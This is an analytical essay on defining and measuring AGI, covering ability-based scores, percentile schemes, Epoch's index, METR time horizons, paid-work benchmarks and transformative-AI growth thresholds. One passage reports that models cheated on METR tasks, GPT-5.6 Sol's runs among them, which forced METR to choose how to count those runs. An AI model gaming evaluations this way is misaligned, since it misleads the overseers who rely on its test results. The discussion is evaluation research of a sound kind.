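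The blog post *Continual Learning* draws the opposite conclusion from the same scores, arguing that zero progress on memory storage makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. It is right that the scores are a poor basis for a forecast. They rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2029. But ten of those points came from adding vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and that gain can't be repeated. Extending the line also means assuming that memory storage will improve, although its score didn't change between the two models. But "impossible" is too strong, because a forecaster can also look at how research on memory is going.

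Khoja's threshold is more lenient than it looks. A system with only half the marks for memory storage would still reach 95% if it had full marks for the other nine abilities.

A strong ability can also mask a missing one. A model that can't learn a company's code over several months can reread all of it at the start of each task, and one that gets facts wrong from memory can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

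It is less clear how a tester should mark a system that keeps notes. It could answer several of the example questions about memory, such as what was on last week's shopping list. People use notes too, but a person who needed them to recall every conversation would have a serious memory disorder. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds a related gap in this definition, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

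### How much one ability can make up for another

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores. Combining the scores into one number requires deciding how far strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. The arithmetic mean lets strength offset weakness completely.

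*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces this mean with a family of means that depend on a number *p*. Each is the *p*-th root of the average of the scores' *p*-th powers. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, this is ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/*p*). With *p* = 1 it is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest scores.

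| Kind of mean | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-5's ten scores | Can a strength make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 50 | 50 | 57 | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 50 | 30 | 0 | Partly: doubling one score offsets halving another |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 50 | 18 | 0 | Only a little |
| Minimum (*p* → −∞) | 50 | 10 | 0 | No |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because the scores are multiplied together and it scored 0 for memory storage. This is a harsh result for a system with full marks in two abilities. It is also unstable, since a tester who gave GPT-5 a 1 for memory storage instead of a 0 would have raised its geometric mean to 39. A score of 30 would have raised the geometric mean to 54, but the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60.

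Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. This figure has little meaning, because a smaller replacement would have lowered it.

Fourati's main proposal is to average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one mean. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 7%. (Fourati's GPT-5 scores average 58, one point above the published total.) This measure is less sensitive to the replacement, since GPT-5 would still score about 22% with a true zero. Hendrycks and colleagues' amnesiac system would fall from 90% to about 36% if it had full marks for everything except memory storage.

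As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% on it is closer to the model's ARC-AGI-2 scores, 10% and 18% at two settings, than its arithmetic mean is. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance. The best ARC-AGI-2 score has since passed 90%, and a system could score that high without any improvement in long-term memory.

The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system is AGI under the definition, because each of these means reaches 100 only if all ten scores are 100. It does affect claims that a system is halfway to AGI, and any bet that sets its threshold below 100%, as Khoja's forecast does. A bettor could avoid the problem by setting a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a similar rule for levels of autonomy, under which a system reaches a level only if it passes the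 threshold in every family of tests.

The weights matter as much as the kind of mean. In the version of the theory with 16 abilities, storing and retrieving long-term memories count as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory of human abilities but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. Under that scheme, a system with full marks for every mental ability and none for sensing and movement would score 50%.

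### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Google DeepMind, which had proposed levels of AGI in 2023, published a different scheme in March 2026. In it, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these faculties.

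The DeepMind list leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues think should be measured separately because it depends partly on hardware and the network. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed the same weight as reasoning. The DeepMind list also includes some abilities that exams rarely test, such as remembering to do something at the right time and forgetting outdated information.

Burnell and colleagues want private tasks and an independent third party to check both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, since a system may do well at multiple choice and badly when it has to write its own answer. The testers then calculate what percentage of the human sample the system beats on each faculty. They report the ten percentiles with an estimate of uncertainty and don't combine them into a total.

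The March paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems, so it has no measured result to compare with GPT-5's 57%. Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks were not good enough to produce one. Many of the benchmarks are public, and the researchers found large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They said they were working with academics to build private tests.

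### Which people to compare with

A percentile depends on who is in the sample. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3 scored higher than online workers but far lower than the estimated score for experts. Burnell and colleagues propose a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of them can probably do very little calculus, so a system could beat the median in calculus with a few correct answers. It would have to master the subject to earn full marks under the scoring that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

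Most people don't beat the median on every faculty. If scores on the ten faculties followed a bell curve and any two had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, it would be one in 1,024. A system that beats the median on all ten is therefore more evenly capable than most people in the sample, although none of its abilities need be remarkable.

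Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which could match almost anyone in the sample on anything. They would still scrutinize it further before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. The sample also has to be large, because with 100 participants the 99th percentile depends on how one or two people happened to do that day.

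These choices suit different purposes. A comparison with ordinary adults fits the idea of AGI as human-level intelligence, and testers can recruit them. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant needs a comparison with accountants. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also reduces a system to one number, but it doesn't start from a list of human abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which resembles the item response theory that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If some questions appear on both exams, the examiners can use them to tell which exam was harder and adjust the marks.

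Comparing AI models raises the same problem, because older models were tested on easy benchmarks and newer ones on hard benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

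Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. In practice, the scores are known, and a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to place the others on the same scale.

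This produces a much longer record than any single exam can. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on a very hard maths test, and two recent models would get nearly everything right on an easy one, but the combined scale can separate all four. It also predicts results that weren't used to build it. Its capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

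The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by 10, or if every capability and difficulty doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. The published index uses different but equally arbitrary units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

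The index has no threshold for AGI. Ho and colleagues fitted it only to AI models, so it doesn't show where a person would score. Epoch AI could give people the same benchmarks, but a single number would describe them badly. Ordinary adults do worse than GPT-3 on MMLU, yet they find most ARC-AGI puzzles easy. A capability score low enough to explain their MMLU results would be far too low to explain their ARC-AGI results.

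Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do, and their results include exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on a benchmark that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The choice of benchmarks also limits the index. *Frontier Lag* groups them into coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these groups covers long-term memory, the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, so a model could keep rising on the index without improving at it.

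A forecasting site could ask when a model will first reach 200 on Epoch AI's index. The question would be easy to settle as long as Epoch AI kept publishing the index, but nobody knows whether a system that scores 200 would be AGI.

### Whether human abilities describe machines

The usual objection to the two cognitive schemes is that psychologists identified these abilities by studying people. A person's memory, hearing and reasoning share a brain, a childhood and a genome. A language model has none of these, so there is no particular reason to expect its abilities to group the same way.

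Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how models' scores on different tests group together, treating the models like people taking an IQ test. In humans, a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores across mental tests. For 19 language models on five text benchmarks, it accounted for 90%. An earlier study of 591 models had found 66%.

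This doesn't establish that language models have more general intelligence than people, in the statistical sense, because the models aren't independent subjects. Developers try to improve on earlier models, so later models tend to do better than early ones on every test, which by itself makes scores on different tests correlate. The models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them with the benchmarks in mind.

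The factor may also be weakening. Across four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A second factor seemed to separate searching for a solution from recalling facts, but the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm it.

His benchmarks cover maths, programming and knowledge, so they can't show whether machines have anything like the ten human abilities. GPT-5's profile suggests that these abilities don't group in machines as they do in people. It was normal for a language model to have perfect scores in maths and writing but no ability to store a new memory, a combination that would make a person a remarkable medical case.

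Hendrycks and colleagues justify the human list on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They therefore judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. For example, a language model takes in text directly, without seeing letters, and they ask only that it understand the text at least as well as a person who reads it.

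This is a good reply on the question of definition. If AGI means matching people, the list has to describe human abilities, however a machine's abilities group together. A system that can't remember what happened yesterday fails to match people, whether or not memory is a separate part of its design.

The objection is more serious for the tests themselves. An IQ test can be short because psychologists know from large samples that someone who can repeat eight digits backwards will probably do well on other working-memory tasks. Nobody has established this for machines, and a developer can train a model on digits alone. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound. A few tasks that are enough to measure an ability in a person may therefore reveal very little about a machine. Testers would have to give a machine many more tasks, in more varied forms, before the same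 score could support the same claim.

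## The length of work a system can complete

A system can score well on tests of each mental ability and still be unable to combine those abilities in a job that takes a week. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* for each task.

A one-second AGI would have to answer trivia questions and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would have to write an operating system or supervise a large project. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split a longer project into parts that don't require understanding the whole. A commenter objected that in mathematics, finding the right way to split a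 problem is often the hard part.

Ngo's definition replaces a yes-or-no question with a length of time. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. Nobody could check this, because no test covers most cognitive tasks. METR measures something narrower, the time horizon, and its chart of the results has become one of the most common bases for AI forecasts.

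### How METR measures a time horizon

The method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can usually check whether an answer is right.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

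Next, METR puts the AI model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that Epoch AI's index uses, to predict the chance of success for each task length:

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 0.8.

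The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

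A system can succeed every time on some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first third could rely on it for those.

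Task length is a reasonable measure of difficulty for this kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR attributes this to agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they usually have the skills for each step.

### How much the required reliability matters

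METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks, and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, rounds the first figure to 4 hours 50 minutes.

These two points determine the slope. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a *β* of about 0.41 per doubling. The formula then gives a horizon for any success rate.

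| Required success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's curve |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's curve |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Extrapolation from the two figures above |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolation far outside the measured range |

In Ngo's terms, the same model could count as a five-hour system or a seven-second one, depending on how often it has to succeed. A programmer who can check a result in ten minutes may be happy with a system that fails half the time, but a company that wants software to pay its staff without supervision would need a more reliable one.

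The curve is probably wrong for very short tasks, so the seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR reported in March 2025 that models already succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 is better than any of those models. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

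A related problem is that a small change in ability can produce a large change in the 80% horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of the range where small changes in ability have this effect.

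People aren't perfectly reliable either. METR's contractors failed some of the tasks, and METR leaves those attempts out of the averages. Anyone who requires 99% reliability of an AGI should first check whether experts would reach that on the same tasks.

### The latest horizons and their limits

| System | 50% horizon | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Mostly software tasks |
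| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | At least 16 hours | METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week | New tasks, most with estimated human times |

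The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take it literally. The tests contain few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a person would need for many of those. The top of the confidence interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress at the recent rate.

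Despite these doubts, Cotra concluded that her January 2026 forecast had been too cautious. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to that median.

METR had to replace its tasks to measure anything longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. The working week is therefore a rougher figure than GPT-5's two hours.

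A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* had found the same rate in the previous version of the tests. Before 2024, the increase was about threefold each year. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November results show no slowdown so far.

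The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's contractors were unusually slow or fast. Counting the contractors' failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

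METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a 12-hour task ten times, with four honest successes, three successes by cheating and three failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the tester discards those runs. The first rate suggests a 50% horizon below 12 hours, while the other two suggest one above 12 hours.

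Forecasters have few measurements other than METR's time horizons, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of the public evidence. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results share the same error. Costa also found no simple conversion between scores on METR's old and new versions.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests are based on paid work, and they seem at first to contradict each other. OpenAI published the first, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, all with high total wages and mostly done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

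Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

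Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to use specialised software and look at or listen to the result. The projects are also longer, averaging about 29 hours of human work, compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks.

A long project can also fail because of one bad part. If an agent does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project only 2.8% of the time. An agent could therefore do well on a test of short assignments and fail almost every project in a test of long ones, and both results could be correct. This is only an illustration, because the parts of a real project aren't independent.

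Neither launch result describes the systems of December 2026. The Remote Labor Index score predates Astra by almost a year, during which the time horizons METR measures grew about tenfold. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test. That gain doesn't show how the model compares with people, and outsiders can't repeat the test because it is internal.

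OpenAI gave a more useful figure on reliability at the same launch. It says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial analysis using real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, that would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt. The 62.5% should matter more to an employer who wants the same report done properly every month.

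### Whether checkable tasks represent ordinary jobs

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can do an eight-hour working day. Its contractors come to each task without background, like new employees, while most professionals already know their projects, colleagues and clients. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can mark. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole of their work than under automatic checks.

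A system with a horizon of several hours may still fail at a five-minute task if the person who usually does it relies on knowledge the system lacks. An executive assistant can move a meeting in five minutes only because she has spent months learning what she needs to know, such as that the boss won't meet this client before lunch and that another guest has already moved twice. In March 2025 METR observed that models could not reliably do this kind of job, even though they beat experts on many exams.

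OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's researchers' tasks on their own in March and in October, with separate success rates for two groups of tasks. If tasks are treated as about 2.8 hours long in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, METR's formula turns each month's two rates into a rough horizon for real work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
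|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon (extrapolated) | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. These results are only suggestive, because each curve is based on only two numbers and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

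They do agree with a more detailed analysis by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the gap grew between June and October.

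Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers that METR's times represent, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale might take that expert one hour. Even after correcting for a full factor of ten, METR-based estimates would be three or four times too long. Naam is right that the charts mislead people about real work, although they aren't wrong about what they measure.

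Whether a system can complete a task depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A single time horizon for AI research would hide these differences. Across all paid work, METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude.

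METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the designs would be useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal is slightly more positive, reporting that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

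Judgement may lag behind because it is harder to train. A model can practise programming and olympiad maths against an automatic checker, but no program can mark its choice of research topic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and maths, and warned that progress may not have sped up in work with less easily checked answers. A test made of checkable tasks therefore measures the abilities that AI developers are best able to improve.

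### From a horizon to an automated coder

Forecasters turn horizons into dates by choosing a milestone and guessing how long a horizon it requires. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid AI progress, uses a milestone called the automated coder, a system that could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, used to think such a system would need a horizon of three years. In April 2026 he lowered his estimate to one year.

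If the current horizon is *h*, the required horizon is *H*, and horizons double every *D* months, the wait is *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. The table assumes that a working year is 2,000 hours and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Starting point | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 40 hours in September 2026 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
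| METR's tasks, 80% success: 4 hours in early 2026, according to Naam | Late 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's real tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | August 2030 | February 2031 |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by less than six months, because a factor of three is only about 1.6 doublings. At the same 80% success rate, starting from real work instead of METR's tasks delays the date by almost two years. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the wait in the first row would rise from 20 months to about 40. The last row assumes that dependable performance on real work will grow as fast as METR's horizons, but so far it doesn't appear to have done so.

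The required horizon is a guess about the gap between tests and jobs. Few programmers work alone for a year on a single task, so a system with a much shorter horizon might replace them if METR's tasks were just like theirs. Someone who thinks the tasks are much cleaner than real programming should require a longer horizon. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about the date, and no result on METR's tests would show which of them is right.

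Forecasters who say AI will soon transform research also have different milestones in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do every digital task, and puts the chance of the first in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. An automated coder is a weaker milestone than either, because a company could automate all its programming and still need people to decide which experiments to run. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, partly because of METR's report that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic.

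A company could test for an automated coder without using horizons, by having one team work for three months with no human programmers and comparing its output with that of a normal team. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar hypothetical question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. That is a lot to give up for a tool, but an automated coder would have to be worth more than all of a team's programmers.

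## Transformative AI defined by its effects

An automated coder could replace every programmer at an AI company and still leave most of the world unchanged for years. People who care mainly about AI's effects on the world often forecast transformative AI instead. The usual comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as those revolutions. Karnofsky was helping Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, decide what to fund, and wanted to know whether AI could matter as much as the largest changes in history.

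Karnofsky admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer definition with three alternatives. AI qualifies if it could, without human help, do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition. It also qualifies if it could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of total wages, worldwide in 2016, for about what it would cost to employ people. Finally, an AI technology such as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons qualifies if it drives the transition itself.

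The second alternative describes an ability, so a system could meet it before anyone lost a job. The first also requires people to agree on what caused the transition, which could take decades.

According to Open Philanthropy, most people who encountered the short definition imagined something much too small, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports. On six measures of human power and well-being, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes after the Black Death or the two world wars.

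### From a comparison to a growth rate

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before METR, quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She explained that the world economy grew by roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and 1% a year after it. Growth is now 2% to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would make it 20% to 30%. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set his threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year.

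An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 690 years | Before the industrial revolution |
| 1% | 70 years | After it |
| 3% | 23 years | Average since 1900 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | One of the thresholds METR lists |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Bottom of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Top of Cotra's range; explosive growth |

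Electrification took 70 years in Britain and the United States, from 1880 to 1950. Davidson points out that it would have taken only seven years if growth had been ten times as fast.

Small differences in the growth threshold compound over time. Cotra told AXRP (2021) that transformative AI would cut the economy's doubling time from 25 years to two and a half, or growth of about 32% a year. At that rate the economy would be 16 times its original size after a decade, compared with about six times at 20%. A bet on transformative AI should therefore specify both the growth rate and how long it has to last.

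The definition should also specify faster growth rather than total growth. Over 80 years, an economy roughly doubles at 1% annual growth and grows more than tenfold at 3%. If total growth were enough, ordinary growth since 1900 would already have exceeded growth during the industrial revolution.

Cotra's threshold also applies to the growth that AI systems could cause, whether or not they do. She asks when there will be systems that would speed up growth tenfold if their owners sold them in a free market and people used them wherever it was profitable. The owners might use them for military advantage instead, and then nobody would observe the growth. Counting potential growth makes sense for someone deciding how to prepare, but it makes the forecast hard to settle. Growth of 30% could show that transformative AI exists, if AI was clearly the cause, but such AI could also exist while growth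 stayed at 3%.

### Three grades of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One, for example, required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what counts as radical. They proposed three grades of transformative AI, all based on changes that no motivated group could reverse in practice.

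Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most of the important areas of life, as electricity did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Karnofsky's and Cotra's definitions belong in the top grade. Two forecasters could therefore both predict "transformative AI by 2035" while one expects a change like the one electricity brought and the other expects the economy to double every three years.

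The grades make such forecasts clearer but are hard to use as resolution criteria. People now depend on electricity so heavily that removing it would kill many of them, but nobody could have shown this when the first power stations opened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also grade a technology by its potential, so someone has to judge what it could do. They thought existing AI surveillance technology could plausibly reach the lowest grade if enough governments used it.

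### Avoiding arguments about intelligence

Cotra told AXRP that people used to respond to forecasts of AGI by asking whether a machine could have feelings or love. The answers don't affect whether AI will transform the economy, so a definition based on effects lets forecasters ignore those questions. Such a definition also covers change caused by either one program or thousands of specialised ones, whereas Metaculus' definitions of AGI require a single system.

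It also doesn't matter under this definition whether a system learns efficiently or has just had a huge amount of practice, a distinction central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she thought a system might not need to learn new things as quickly as people do. It could do useful programming because it had memorised more than any human programmer, and it could start a transformation by speeding up AI research.

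The disadvantage is that forecasters can't tell from the definition what kind of system to look for. Cotra accepted this when AXRP's host raised it. In her own forecast, she used a proxy, the date when someone could afford the computing power to train a single model that would transform the economy if people ran copies of it everywhere. She had to estimate how capable that model would need to be and based her estimate on the human brain, so her forecast relied on the comparison with people that the definition avoids.

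### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This is halfway between the two approaches, because the definition is based on what a system can do but uses the economy to decide which abilities count. Checking whether a system meets it requires a list of work, a set of prices and a rule about whether the system has to be doing the work already.

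Suppose a country has 60 manual workers who earn $10,000 a year each and 40 office workers who earn $40,000. An AI that can do all the office work can do 40% of the jobs, which account for 73% of the wages, so it passes only if "most" refers to wages rather than jobs. Neither measure counts unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

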